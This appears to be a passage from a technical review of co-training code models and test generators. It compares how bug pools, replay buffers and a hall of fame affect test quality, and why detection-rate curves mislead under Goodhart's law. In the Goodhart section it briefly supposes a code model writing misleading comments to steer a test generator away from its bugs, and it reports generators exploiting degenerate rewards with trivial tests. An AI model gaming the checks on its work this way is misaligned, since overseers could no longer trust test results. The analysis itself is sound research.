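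Jangra and Muresan measured the variety of algorithms, not bugs, but many bugs can occur only in certain algorithms. The two-pointer solution to `threeSum` can return a triplet twice, but it can't use the same list element twice, because its three positions are always different. A solution that looks up the third number in a hash table might, on `[-2, 1, 5]` with target 0, count the single 1 twice and return −2, 1, 1 instead of an empty list. If the coder always uses two pointers, its pool will never contain this bug, however often the training software refills the pool.

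### Does a fresh pool produce better tests?

The TCS paper has the closest published comparison between fresh and stored bugs. Its baseline is the fine-tuned model from the previous section, which learned from stored mistakes made by a 32-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 programs per problem from that larger model and trained the baseline for three passes over the data. The baseline also learned to write code from the larger model's correct solutions.

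The table shows the accuracy of best-of-N selection from each model's own solutions, using either its own tests or a separate reward model. The reward model scores programs without running them and is the same in every row.

| Model and benchmark | Stored bugs, reward model | Stored bugs, own tests | TCS, reward model | TCS, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TACO | 14.32% | 15.12% | 15.66% | 20.52% |
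| 7 billion, TACO | 27.45% | 27.32% | 31.11% | 35.35% |
| 1.5 billion, LiveCodeBench | 23.67% | 24.33% | 24.01% | 27.47% |
| 7 billion, LiveCodeBench | 43.23% | 44.67% | 43.01% | 48.79% |

The TCS models are ahead in every row when they use their own tests, but part of that lead comes from better solutions. In a single attempt, the 7-billion-parameter TCS model solves 24.09% of TACO problems and 37.03% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 18.92% and 32.14% for the baseline. Measured from these starting points, as in the previous section, TCS gains more from its tests than the baseline does on TACO, but slightly less on LiveCodeBench.

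Comparing gains isn't entirely fair either, because a stronger coder has fewer errors left to avoid. On LiveCodeBench, the tests remove 18.7% of the 7-billion-parameter TCS model's single-attempt failures and 18.5% of the same-sized baseline's. On TACO, they remove 14.8% for TCS and 10.4% for the baseline.

The reward model is a better reference point because it chooses from the same solutions as the tests do. The 7-billion-parameter TCS model's tests beat it by 4.2 points on TACO and 5.8 on LiveCodeBench. The baseline's tests do 0.1 points worse than the reward model on TACO and 1.4 points better on LiveCodeBench. The smaller models show the same pattern, which is good evidence that TCS produces better tests. However, the reward model may be less reliable on the TCS model's programs, since on LiveCodeBench it scores slightly lower when choosing from the stronger 7-billion-parameter coder's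 solutions than from the weaker one's.

TCS produces better tests, but that doesn't show that fresh bugs are the reason. The baseline's bugs came from a much larger model, so the two sets of bugs differ in source as well as age. The training methods also differ, since supervised fine-tuning trains only on successful tests, whereas GRPO also makes unsuccessful tests less likely.

A CURE experiment suggests that the training method matters even when the faulty solutions are new. Wang and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the samples that had earned positive rewards, and the results were worse. They describe changing only how the model learned from its samples, so both versions should have had new faulty solutions to work with. Some of the TCS lead could therefore come from reinforcement learning alone. Separating this effect from that of new faulty solutions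 would require a second TCS run with the same rewards and training budget, in which Stage 2 kept using one stored set of the coder's early mistakes.

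## Can fresh bugs, replayed failures or manufactured bugs keep the pool useful?

A stored pool of bugs becomes outdated as the coder trains, while a constantly refilled one loses the mistakes that the coder has stopped making. The possible remedies differ mainly in which bugs they keep.

| Remedy | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| TCS's buffer | faulty programs from recent training steps | older programs, and any it has already used |
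| Code-A1's Mistake Book | tests that earlier solutions failed | tests that later solutions pass often enough |
| ATGen's replacement rule | wrong programs that pass the current test | programs that the current test breaks |
| A hall of fame | opponents from the whole of training | little or nothing |

### TCS's rolling buffer

In Stage 2 of TCS, the test generator trains on a buffer of the coder's faulty programs. TCS adds new failures at each step and deletes programs once they are more than $T_b$ steps old or have been used in a prompt. Stage 1 also collects correct programs, which no valid test could break. TCS empties the buffer before Stage 2 begins, which removes these programs.

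The age limit probably does more to keep the buffer fresh than deletion after use does. Xu and colleagues use batches of 128 prompts and sample 16 responses to each. If half the prompts ask for code, the coder writes 1,024 solutions per step. At the 7-billion-parameter model's final TACO accuracy of 24%, about 780 of those solutions are faulty. The other 64 prompts use only 64 faulty solutions, so more than nine in ten of the faulty solutions expire unused.

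This surplus makes the buffer hard to exhaust. CURE needs correct and faulty solutions to the same problem in one batch, but TCS can draw on failures from any problem. In this example, the coder would produce fewer than 64 faulty programs per step only after about 94% of its solutions were correct. By then, most of the faulty programs would probably be attempts at the hardest problems.

However, once the coder stops making a particular mistake, programs with that bug disappear from the buffer within $T_b$ steps. A longer window delays this, but it doesn't give the generator more practice on rare bugs. A bug found in 1% of the coder's faulty programs appears in about 1% of the buffer's programs, whatever its size.

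Xu and colleagues list many of their training settings but not the value of $T_b$, and their ablations (runs that remove or change one component) don't vary it, so the buffer could cover a few steps or most of Stage 2. Testing several values would take a lot of compute, since one training run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 720 hours on an H100 GPU.

An ablation by Xu and colleagues shows the value of rewarding tests for breaking the coder's current programs. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model with the Stage 1 reward throughout, so its tests got no extra reward for breaking a program. Both models solved about 24% of TACO problems in a single attempt. They then selected among 16 solutions per problem, first using one public test, then adding the model's own tests.

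| Training | Public test only | Public test and own tests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 reward only | 35.83% | 36.70% | +0.87 |
| Both stages | 36.26% | 39.40% | +3.14 |

The two models are equally good coders, so the larger gain is fairly clear evidence of better tests. But the bugs may not have to be recent, since Stage 2 might have done just as well with old, stored bugs.

### The Mistake Book

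Code-A1's Mistake Book stores the tests that earlier solutions failed, not the solutions themselves, and keeps a counter for each test. The counter goes up when a solution fails the test and down when one passes, and the software deletes the test when the counter reaches zero. The appendix of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives this rule, but the main text describes a simpler one that removes a test once the current solutions pass it. The appendix shows sample entries with counts as high as 12, which suggests that the training runs used the counter.

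The protection is temporary. Suppose the counter for the `threeSum` test on `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` is 6 after the first visit to the question. On the next visit, seven of the eight new solutions pass the test and one fails. If each failure adds one to the counter and each pass subtracts one, it ends at 6 + 1 − 7 = 0, and the software deletes the test even though one solution in eight still returns the same triplet twice. If the bug is common again by the third visit, the coder loses no reward for it unless the test generator writes a similar test.

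The Mistake Book also has little time to influence training. Each question comes up only about three times, and no question has stored tests before its second visit, at step 38 or later. A stored test can therefore affect the coder on at most two later visits.

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter models again without the Mistake Book:

| Measure | With the Mistake Book | Without it |
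|---|---|---|
| Coder, HumanEval+ | 72.69% | 69.66% |
| Coder, MBPP+ | 63.33% | 63.94% |
| Coder, BigCodeBench | 34.82% | 33.73% |
| Test generator, correct tests (pass@5) | 27.05% | 25.50% |
| Test generator, mutation score (mut@5) | 26.41% | 27.41% |
| Test generator, combined score | 7.14 | 6.99 |

The Mistake Book mainly helps the coder. Without it, the coder's average over the three benchmarks falls from 56.95% to 55.78%, below the 56.23% the same model reached when trained on the dataset tests. At this size, Code-A1's advantage over the dataset tests therefore depends on the Mistake Book. Most of the loss is on HumanEval+, where the score falls by three points, or about five of 164 problems. On MBPP+, the coder did slightly better without the Mistake Book.

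The test generator's combined score, which is the product of the two rows above it, hardly changes. Without the Mistake Book, fewer tests are correct but the mutation score is higher. Code-A1's reward formula predicts a shift in this direction, because stored tests halve the weight on making the candidate fail. Removing them shifts the generator's reward toward hard tests and away from correct ones. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

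Wang and colleagues conclude that the Mistake Book stops the coder from forgetting how to avoid old bugs. The coder's scores are consistent with that but don't show it directly. The Mistake Book also gives the coder extra tests that previous solutions failed, which could help even if no old bug came back.

They also cite a surge in fixed bugs after step 38, measured by the number of tests removed from the Mistake Book. But no test can be removed until training reaches its question a second time, which first happens at about that step, so the number would jump then anyway. Researchers could measure forgetting directly by keeping the deleted tests and checking how often later solutions fail them.

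The test generator gets no comparable protection. Its prompts contain only current solutions, so it never has to catch a bug that the coder has stopped making.

### ATGen's search for harder bugs

*ATGen*'s main method searches GPT-4o-mini's ordinary solutions for one that passes the current test but fails the human-written suite. The paper describes a code generator that "continuously crafts harder bugs", but GPT-4o-mini doesn't change and sees only the problem statement. The bugs get harder only because a better test lets fewer faulty programs through.

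The software can look for a replacement for every program or only for those the test generator already exposes as faulty. The table compares both rules with a fixed pool. It shows the detection rate with one test per program on 911 programs that weren't used in training. The difficulty levels divide these programs into thirds by how often an untrained 7-billion-parameter model exposed them.

| Model and pool | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
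|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, fixed pool | 29.96% | 40.92% | 29.93% | 19.07% |
| 3 billion, replace every program | 32.38% | 42.90% | 32.89% | 21.38% |
| 3 billion, replace broken programs | 30.95% | 40.92% | 32.56% | 19.40% |
| 7 billion, fixed pool | 34.02% | 47.85% | 35.85% | 18.42% |
| 7 billion, replace every program | 34.57% | 47.19% | 36.84% | 19.73% |
| 7 billion, replace broken programs | 36.99% | 51.15% | 38.81% | 21.05% |

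Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning itself. Training on the fixed pool raised the 7-billion-parameter model's detection rate from 14.4% to 34.0%, and the better replacement rule raised it only 3.0 points more, to 37.0%, a gain of about 27 programs. An appendix gives 36.2% instead of 37.0% for what appears to be the same setting, which would reduce the gain to 2.2 points. Which replacement rule works better depends on the size of the model.

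A method meant to remove a ceiling on difficulty should help most with hard bugs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing broken programs added 3.3 points on easy bugs and 2.6 on hard ones. The gain on hard bugs is larger relative to its baseline, but it amounts to only eight programs.

*ATGen* also compares the fixed and changing pools under three training setups. The changing pool raised the share of correct expected outputs by 1.2 to 5.7 points. The share of inputs that could expose the bug, given a correct expected output, rose by 1.1 and 1.5 points in two setups and fell by 1.2 points in the third. The harder programs seem to have improved the expected outputs at least as much as the choice of inputs.

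The search for harder programs usually fails:

| Maximum attempts | Harder program found | Correct expected outputs | Inputs that could expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1% | 74.09% | 47.96% |
| 20 | 23.0% | 72.99% | 49.50% |
| 30 | 23.7% | 70.69% | 49.94% |

If every search had the same chance of success at each attempt, the success rate would rise from 17.1% after ten attempts to 31% after 20 and 43% after 30. The actual rate barely rises after 20, so for many problems GPT-4o-mini probably makes few or no mistakes that meet both conditions.

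The extra attempts also seem to help little. If the generator predicts outputs equally well for inputs that reveal the bug and inputs that don't, about 36% of its tests both expose the bug and have the correct output after ten attempts, compared with 35% after 30. Even with a limit of ten attempts, replacing all 16,822 training programs could require about 168,000 new programs in a single pass through the data.

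The search conditions also favour correct programs that the human-written suite wrongly rejects, because a correct program passes every valid test. Suppose 5% of the programs that fail the suite are actually correct, and the current test catches 65% of the faulty ones. Then 13% of the programs that fail the suite but pass the current test are correct. If the test improves until it catches 90% of faulty programs, that share rises to 34%. The generator can never earn a detection reward on these correct programs. This effect is inferred from the method, and the experiments did not measure it.

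Harder bugs don't necessarily make a test suite more varied either. In best-of-N selection on the APPS benchmark, ten ATGen tests per problem gave 35.0% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for UTGen and 38.3% for human-written tests. Adding more ATGen tests improved accuracy only slightly, which *ATGen* attributes to rewarding the generator for finding one effective test.

### Asking a model to write bugs

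Asking GPT-4o-mini for a program that passes the current test but fails others takes less work than searching for one. It would also keep the pool full no matter how good ordinary coders became. But the bugs may be unnatural. *ATGen*'s prompt includes an example program for adding two numbers, which prints the sum if the first number is below 5 and prints 0 otherwise.

These manufactured bugs did worse than a fixed pool of ordinary mistakes, which gave the 7-billion-parameter model a detection rate of 34.0%:

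| Programs replaced | Natural mistakes | Manufactured bugs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.57% | 30.73% |
| Only those already broken | 36.22% | 32.71% |

*ATGen* concludes that training on manufactured bugs makes a generator worse at finding realistic ones. But the test programs came from GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes, as did the natural bugs used in training, which gives the generator trained on natural bugs an advantage. The experiment doesn't show how either generator would do against a different coder's bugs.

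Changing the source of the new bugs while keeping the same base model, problems and training method made a difference of 3.5 to 3.8 points. This is some evidence that the contents of the pool affect what a generator learns to catch.

### A hall of fame of old bugs

The problem of forgetting old opponents predates language models. In evolutionary computing, researchers improve a population of candidate programs by repeatedly selecting and changing the best ones. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) credits Hillis with showing that evolving difficult tests alongside the solutions can stop the search from settling on a poor answer. It also describes the danger of "red queen" dynamics, where both sides keep changing without getting better. UTRL would be an example if bug A returned once the generator stopped testing for it.

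In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a remedy called a hall of fame. It saves strong individuals from past generations, and new opponents face a sample of them as well as the current population. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing StarCraft II, used a more elaborate version called league training. Frozen copies of earlier players stayed in the league, and the main players were matched more often with opponents they struggled against. The league also included players trained to find weaknesses in the others.

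A hall of fame for a test generator would contain faulty solutions from many past checkpoints of the coder. CURE, UTRL, Code-A1 and TCS all score tests against current or recent solutions, so their results don't show how well a hall of fame would work. Suppose the coder from the earlier example, which makes bugs A to D, stops making A and later B, and the programs that would have had those bugs are now correct. The table shows each bug's share of the faulty solutions.

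| Bug | At the start | After fixing A | After fixing A and B | Equal mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 62.5% | 0% | 29% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 67% | 34% |
| D | 5% | 12.5% | 33% | 17% |

In the mixed pool, the most common bug is only twice as common as the rarest, down from twelve times at the start. But if each test catches one bug and is scored on its own, a generator that can't see the program still gets the most reward by testing only for C. A hall of fame therefore needs either a reward for the whole suite, as in UTRL, or a generator that reads the program, as in TCS.

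Storing the programs would take little space. Code-A1's coder writes 2,048 solutions per step, or about 227,000 over the run, which would fill about 230 megabytes at a kilobyte each. Running the tests takes more resources. Adding 16 old programs per problem to CURE would double the runs on generated tests, from 256 to 512. TCS would need no extra runs if old programs replaced some of the new ones in its prompts.

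The system would still have to choose which programs to keep. Silva and Perera keep programs that pass and fail a unique combination of tests, even if their other scores are low. In the earlier example of finding the largest number, the two solutions that start `best` at 0 have the same results on every test, so this rule would keep only one of them. It would also keep the solution that returns the last number, because its results are different. Each detectable bug would then count about equally, no matter how often the coder made it.

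This rule can't recognise a bug that no test has exposed yet, because the faulty program gets the same test results as a correct one. BACE evolves code and tests for one problem at a time without training the language model, so its results don't show whether the rule would improve a trained test generator.

Choosing opponents by difficulty, as AlphaStar did, would have the same weakness as ATGen's search. Correct programs that the dataset tests reject would look like the hardest opponents, so the generator would keep training on programs that have no bugs to find. A hall of fame also contains only mistakes that this coder has already made.

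### Freshness or coverage?

Tests for old bugs take up space in the test suite that tests for current bugs could use. For example, if the coder has fixed bugs A and B, and the generator can write only two tests that each catch one bug, testing for A and B leaves no test for a current bug.

| Bugs tested | Caught from the present coder | Caught from the first checkpoint | Caught from the equal mix |
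|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 100% | 15% | 51% |
| B and C | 67% | 35% | 63% |

If the reward is for the whole suite, a fresh pool favours testing for C and D, while the equal mix favours testing for B and C. The mix makes the generator less useful to the current code model but more useful for code that still contains B. With four tests, the generator could cover every bug.

A smaller share of old programs could avoid much of this problem. If half of the old programs come from each earlier checkpoint, C and D remain the best pair until old programs make up about 49% of the pool. Suppose old programs make up 10% and the generator can write three tests. Once the suite covers C and D, a third test earns no detection reward on the fresh pool, but a test for B adds about 0.04 when the old programs are included. Training would then reward the generator for using its spare test on an old bug while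 keeping the tests for current ones. This calculation leaves out the training time that the generator would still spend on bugs the present coder doesn't make.

The right mix of bugs depends on how the tests will be used. The coder's current bugs matter most when the tests reward that coder or select among its solutions. Testing other people's code requires wider coverage, including bugs the coder has never made.

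Researchers have mostly tested the published remedies for narrower purposes than keeping the pool useful. The Mistake Book most clearly benefits the coder, and ATGen measured its replacement rules' detection rates on bugs from the same model that supplied the training bugs. Xu and colleagues didn't test the buffer's age limit separately. Of these measures, only the mutation score in the Mistake Book ablation doesn't depend on a particular coder's mistakes, and it was slightly better without the Mistake Book.

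## Why does the detection rate stop measuring test quality?

The easiest way to follow training is to plot the detection rate, or the reward built on it, at each step. Each point depends on both the generator that wrote the tests and the coder whose faulty solutions they ran on. Co-training changes both models, so the plot doesn't measure test quality alone.

### A rate that depends on two models

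Suppose researchers save both models at several checkpoints. Let $D(i,j)$ be the detection rate of the generator from checkpoint $i$ on the faulty solutions of the coder from checkpoint $j$. If every faulty solution has exactly one kind of bug,

$$D(i,j) = \sum_b s_b(j)\,q_b(i)$$

where $s_b(j)$ is bug $b$'s share of that coder's faulty solutions and $q_b(i)$ is the probability that the generator's valid tests catch $b$. The training log contains $D(1,1)$, $D(2,2)$, $D(3,3)$ and so on. It never contains $D(2,1)$, which would show how the newer generator does against the older coder.

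In the four-bug example, the coder at checkpoint 1 makes bugs A, B, C and D in the proportions 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. By checkpoint 2, it no longer makes A. The generator tests only for A at checkpoint 1 and only for B at checkpoint 2. The last column of the table uses a fixed panel with the same number of programs for each bug. The last row shows an alternative checkpoint 2 where the generator's test suites catch both A and C.

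| Generator | Coder 1's bugs | Coder 2's bugs | Equal-weight panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1, catches A | **0.60** | 0 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 2, catches B | 0.25 | **0.625** | 0.25 |
| Alternative checkpoint 2, catches A and C | 0.70 | **0.25** | 0.50 |

A training log would contain only the bold numbers. If the generator moves from A to B, the logged rate rises from 0.60 to 0.625, which looks like a small improvement. But the rate falls by more than half against the first coder, rises from zero against the second, and doesn't change on the panel.

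The rise of 0.025 also cannot be divided cleanly between the two models, because each model's share depends on which one is replaced first. Replacing the coder first lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0, so the new generator then accounts for a gain of 0.625. Replacing the generator first lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.25, so the same generator accounts for a loss of 0.35.

The alternative generator is the more worrying case because a developer who used the log to decide when to stop training would discard it, even though it is the better generator. It beats the checkpoint 1 generator on all three pools and covers twice as much of the panel, yet the logged detection rate falls from 0.60 to 0.25.

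UTRL provides measured values for part of this table, because Lee and colleagues trained one model at a time. The detection reward dropped from 0.626 to 0.375 when they updated the coder, then recovered to 0.447 when they trained the generator again. The final reward was 0.179 lower than before the coder update, even though the reward rose during both phases of generator training. The missing entry is the retrained generator's score against the original coder, which would show whether the generator lost old skills while gaining new ones.

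### What the published curves plot

UTRL's alternating phases at least show which model was changing. The reward curves for Code-A1, CURE and TCS don't, because Code-A1 trains two separate models in the same steps, while CURE and TCS train a single model in both roles. Wang and colleagues plot the accuracy of the generated tests, the coder's accuracy and the estimated reward over CURE's training, and describe them as "a stable and promising co-evolving pattern". Test accuracy depends on the problems and the generator but not on the coder's bugs. Of the three quantities, only the estimated reward depends on how the tests fare against the coder's faulty solutions, so it is the only one whose standard of measurement shifts as the coder changes.

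CURE's reward also depends on how many solutions are faulty, because it counts rejected solutions. If 10 of 16 solutions are faulty and a valid test rejects 60% of the faulty ones, its reward is 6. If the coder improves until only 5 are faulty, a better test that rejects 80% of them gets a reward of 4, because the maximum has fallen from 10 to 5.

The formula for Code-A1's adversarial reward changes during training, because it includes the Mistake Book's stored tests from about step 38. If a candidate solution passes 80% of the new tests and 50% of the stored ones, the test suite earns an adversarial reward of 0.20 without the stored tests and 0.35 with them, even though neither model has changed.

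Wang and colleagues also compare Code-A1's reward curves across different values of $\alpha$, the weight on validity. They report that the test generator sustains the highest reward at $\alpha = 0.5$, and they take this as a sign that its tests are both valid and effective. But changing $\alpha$ can change the reward even when the tests stay the same. A suite with a validity score of 0.8 and an adversarial score of 0.6 would earn 0.6 when $\alpha = 0$, 0.7 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.8 when $\alpha = 1$. The heights of these curves are therefore weak evidence of which generator writes the best tests.

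The coder's reward has a similar weakness, since easy tests raise the coder's pass rate. This happened in the Code-A1 experiments at $\alpha = 1$, where the coder received what Wang and colleagues call "inflated rewards from trivial tests".

### The Red Queen problem

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into this measurement problem in the 1990s, when they began to evolve populations that compete with each other. It is known as the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each population's progress makes the other's task harder, so both can improve while the score stays flat. A flat score can also hide the cycles that *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes, in which improvements are "transient and oscillatory rather than cumulative".

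In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They saved the best individual from every generation and, after the run, tested each one against the saved opponents from earlier generations. They called the resulting plot "current individual versus ancestral opponent". *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) explains a later variant, the Master Tournament, which uses the best opponents from all generations, including later ones.

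The table of $D(i,j)$ values above is a small Master Tournament. The training log records its diagonal, where no two values are comparable because they come from different versions of both models. A fair comparison keeps one model fixed by using values from the same row or column.

A simple case shows how much the diagonal can hide. Suppose there are four checkpoints and the coder makes only one kind of bug at each. In one run, the coder alternates between A and B, and the generator switches back and forth with it, forgetting the other test each time. In another run, the coder moves through A, B, C and D, and the generator adds a new test each time without losing the old ones. The logged detection rate is 100% at every checkpoint in both runs. The final generators are very different:

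| Final generator | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Coder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run that alternates | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Run that accumulates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against those from much earlier generations, and global progress means doing better against new ones. The generator that switched from A to B made only local progress. Simione and Nolfi wrote that earlier competitive co-evolution experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress. Most often, populations kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

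Language models won't necessarily repeat that record, because a test generator starts with a broad knowledge of programming, whereas the populations in those experiments usually started from scratch. CURE and TCS also reward the coder on dataset tests, which don't change when the generator forgets something. Still, a good training curve isn't evidence against cycling, since a run that cycles can produce an equally good curve.

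Even a full table covers only the bugs that one coder made during one run, so a generator could beat every past version of its partner and still miss other bugs. One early remedy was to bring in opponents from outside. The 2015 review describes a poker experiment in which the researchers added hand-written strategies that stayed the same throughout. The strategies weren't especially good, but they gave a fixed reference point, which is enough for a comparison over time.

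### Goodhart's law is a separate problem

A fixed measure can still mislead if training rewards a model for scoring well on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In machine learning, people usually apply this idea to a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. The harder a model optimises the proxy, the more it exploits the differences between the proxy and the goal.

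In the four-bug example, the coder is frozen at checkpoint 1. If the system scores each test separately, training pushes a four-test suite that covers every bug towards four tests for bug A. The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.60, while the suite's coverage of the equal-weight panel falls from 100% to 25%. Changes in the coder can't explain this drop in coverage, because the coder is frozen.

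*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. The four-test suite is an example of the strong form. A generator that writes only one test per problem would be an example of the weak form, because it catches a quarter of the panel whichever bug it targets. The distinction is useful here, but the paper's proof doesn't carry over directly. In the proof, the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount, and two detection rates can never differ by more than 1.

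*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018. These mechanisms apply to test generators to different degrees.

*Extremal Goodhart* fits the example best. The proxy and the goal rise together in the ordinary range, but strong optimisation pushes the model out of that range. Early in training, a generator that learns to write valid tests will catch more of its partner's bugs and more of everyone else's. Concentrating on the partner's most frequent bug starts to reduce coverage only later, when validity is no longer the main obstacle. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. A small trial run might therefore not reveal the problem.

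*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, because selecting a high score then partly selects luck. If 20 checkpoints have equally good generators and their logged rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest logged rate will on average be about 0.056 above the true rate they all share. A developer who picks the checkpoint at the peak of the curve therefore gets a generator that is no better than the others, even though its logged rate is higher.

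In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. A developer could likewise raise the detection rate without improving the tests, by replacing the coder with one that makes cruder mistakes.

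In *adversarial Goodhart*, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, adversaries try to game the proxy. One example would be a code model that wrote misleading comments to steer the test generator away from a bug. *Scaling Laws* left this mechanism out of its predictions because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that are. The small models in the co-training experiments probably aren't capable enough either, but this is a guess from their size.

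The detection rate can change because the coder's bugs change or because the generator specialises in that coder's bugs, which is a case of Goodhart's law. In ordinary co-training, these effects can partly cancel out, since harder bugs lower the rate while specialisation raises it. Researchers can separate them by freezing one model at a time. If they freeze the generator, any lasting change in the logged rate comes from the coder, as in the drop that followed the coder's update in UTRL. If they freeze the coder and train the generator, the source of bugs stays fixed, so a gain on that coder's bugs that doesn't appear on a wider panel is a sign of Goodhart's law.

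### What happened when Code-A1's reward lost a part

Code-A1's ablations come closest to showing Goodhart's law in a test generator. Wang and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with different rewards and evaluated the tests on part of UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark not used in training. The combined score is again the product of the other two.

| Test generator | Correct tests (pass@5) | Mutation score (mut@5) | Combined score |
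|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.29% | 22.30% | 3.63 |
| Code-A1, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 27.05% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
| Code-A1, no predicted outputs | 11.18% | 21.72% | 2.43 |

With $\alpha = 0$, the reward depends only on making the candidate program fail. The combined score is then 3.94, little better than before training. Code-A1 repairs wrong expected outputs, so a generator trained this way isn't penalized for guessing. Wang and colleagues report that its outputs became much more random and that it found challenging tests by chance instead of learning reliable patterns.

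In the version with no predicted outputs, the generator writes only the function call, and the reference solution supplies the answer. This generator moved towards difficult tests faster than the full system did. But on the benchmark, the share of correct tests fell below its starting level. The mutation score was about the same as before training, so tests that were harder for the partner model were no better at detecting artificial changes to other programs.

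Part of this result arises because the benchmark asks for complete tests, while this generator was trained to write only the inputs. The mutation score also counts only tests with correct outputs, so an input that exposes a fault doesn't count if its expected output is wrong. The drop in correct tests shows that a skill can decay when training doesn't reward it, but it is weaker evidence that the generator chose worse inputs.

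The coder's average accuracy over three benchmarks was only slightly lower with this generator than in the full system (56.59% against 56.95%), and its accuracy on MBPP+ was slightly higher (64.47% against 63.33%). As long as the reference solution supplies the answers, a generator that only chooses inputs can still train a coder nearly as well. But the generator became much worse for users with new problems, who have no reference solution.

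At the other extreme, $\alpha = 1$ rewards validity alone. Wang and colleagues found that the generator then settled on trivial tests, which gave the coder too little to learn from. Like the detection rate, validity stops measuring test quality when the generator is trained to maximize it, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Ranking these settings required outside measurements: the combined score and the coder's benchmark results, which don't depend on $\alpha$ or on the pass rates recorded during training. The combined score is still biased, since a generator can raise it by writing more correct tests without getting better at detecting faulty solutions. But researchers can compare it across runs.

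### CURE's error rates

The theory behind these systems also depends on a particular set of faulty programs. CURE derives its reward from $\mu$, the expected gain per test of a correct solution over a faulty one. This gain depends on $p_{01}$, which is one minus the detection rate of a single valid test, and on $p_{00}$, its counterpart for invalid tests. Both terms depend on the coder as well as the generator.

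The theorem treats these probabilities as constants, which is reasonable for a fixed coder and a fixed generator, but the probabilities change during training. If the coder stops making its most obvious mistakes, $p_{01}$ rises and $\mu$ falls, even if every test stays the same.

This matters for the main evidence for CURE's reward, a $p_{01}$ of 36.5% against 42.2% with the simpler reward for validity. Wang and colleagues measured both rates on LiveBench, but in describing the experiment they don't say whose faulty solutions the tests ran on. If they used the method in their appendix, which samples solutions from the model in training, each generator's tests ran on a different pool of solutions.

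A modest difference between the pools could produce the whole gap. Suppose both generators catch obvious bugs 80% of the time and subtle ones 30% of the time. If obvious bugs make up 67% of one pool and 56% of the other, $p_{01}$ is about 36.5% for the first and 42% for the second. The two coders started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps on the same kind of code reward, so their bugs were probably more alike than that. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the full reward controls these errors better, is therefore more likely. Running both generators on the same set of faulty solutions would show which explanation is right.

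### TCS's selection bound

Xu and colleagues base their theory of best-of-N selection on two rates. The *soundness error* $\alpha$ is the probability that the reference solution fails a generated test. This is the rate of invalid tests and is unrelated to Code-A1's weight $\alpha$. The *counterexample rate* $\delta(C)$ of a wrong candidate $C$ is the probability that a test is valid and $C$ fails it. They define $\delta$ as the lowest counterexample rate among the wrong candidates in the set.

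With $N$ candidates, at least one of them correct, and $K$ independent tests, they prove that if $\delta > \alpha$,

$$\Pr[\text{a wrong candidate wins}] \le (N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{K(\delta-\alpha)^2}{2}\right)$$

The proof compares the correct candidate with one wrong candidate at a time. Each test changes the gap between their scores by at most one point and widens it by at least $\delta - \alpha$ on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sum of independent bounded quantities is to differ greatly from its expected value. It implies that the probability of the wrong candidate catching up shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. Adding this probability over at most $N-1$ wrong candidates gives the factor in front of the exponential.

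In the TACO experiments, $N = K = 16$, and the bound becomes $15\,e^{-8(\delta-\alpha)^2}$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound says nothing unless this expression is below 1. That requires

$$\delta - \alpha > \sqrt{\frac{\ln 15}{8}} \approx 0.58$$

To guarantee an error rate of 5% or less, the margin would have to reach 0.84.

These margins are hard to reach. Only a valid test can be a counterexample, so $\delta$ is at most $1-\alpha$ and the margin is at most $1 - 2\alpha$. If 75% of tests are valid, the level at which TCS moves to Stage 2, the margin is at most 0.50. With 16 tests and 16 candidates, the bound then guarantees nothing, even if every wrong candidate fails every valid test. At least 79% of the tests must be valid before the bound can give any guarantee.

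The bound can also be uninformative when selection is certain to succeed. Suppose all 16 tests are valid, and each wrong candidate fails only the test written for it. A correct candidate passes all 16 tests and a wrong one passes 15, so a correct one is always selected. But a given wrong candidate fails a randomly drawn test with probability only 1/16, so $\delta$ is about 0.06. The formula then gives an upper bound of 14.5 on the error probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

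More tests make the bound stronger in theory. With 64 tests for 16 candidates, a margin of 0.29 is enough for it to say something. Xu and colleagues tried up to four tests per candidate, and accuracy rose each time:

| Model and benchmark | 1 test per candidate | 2 tests | 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
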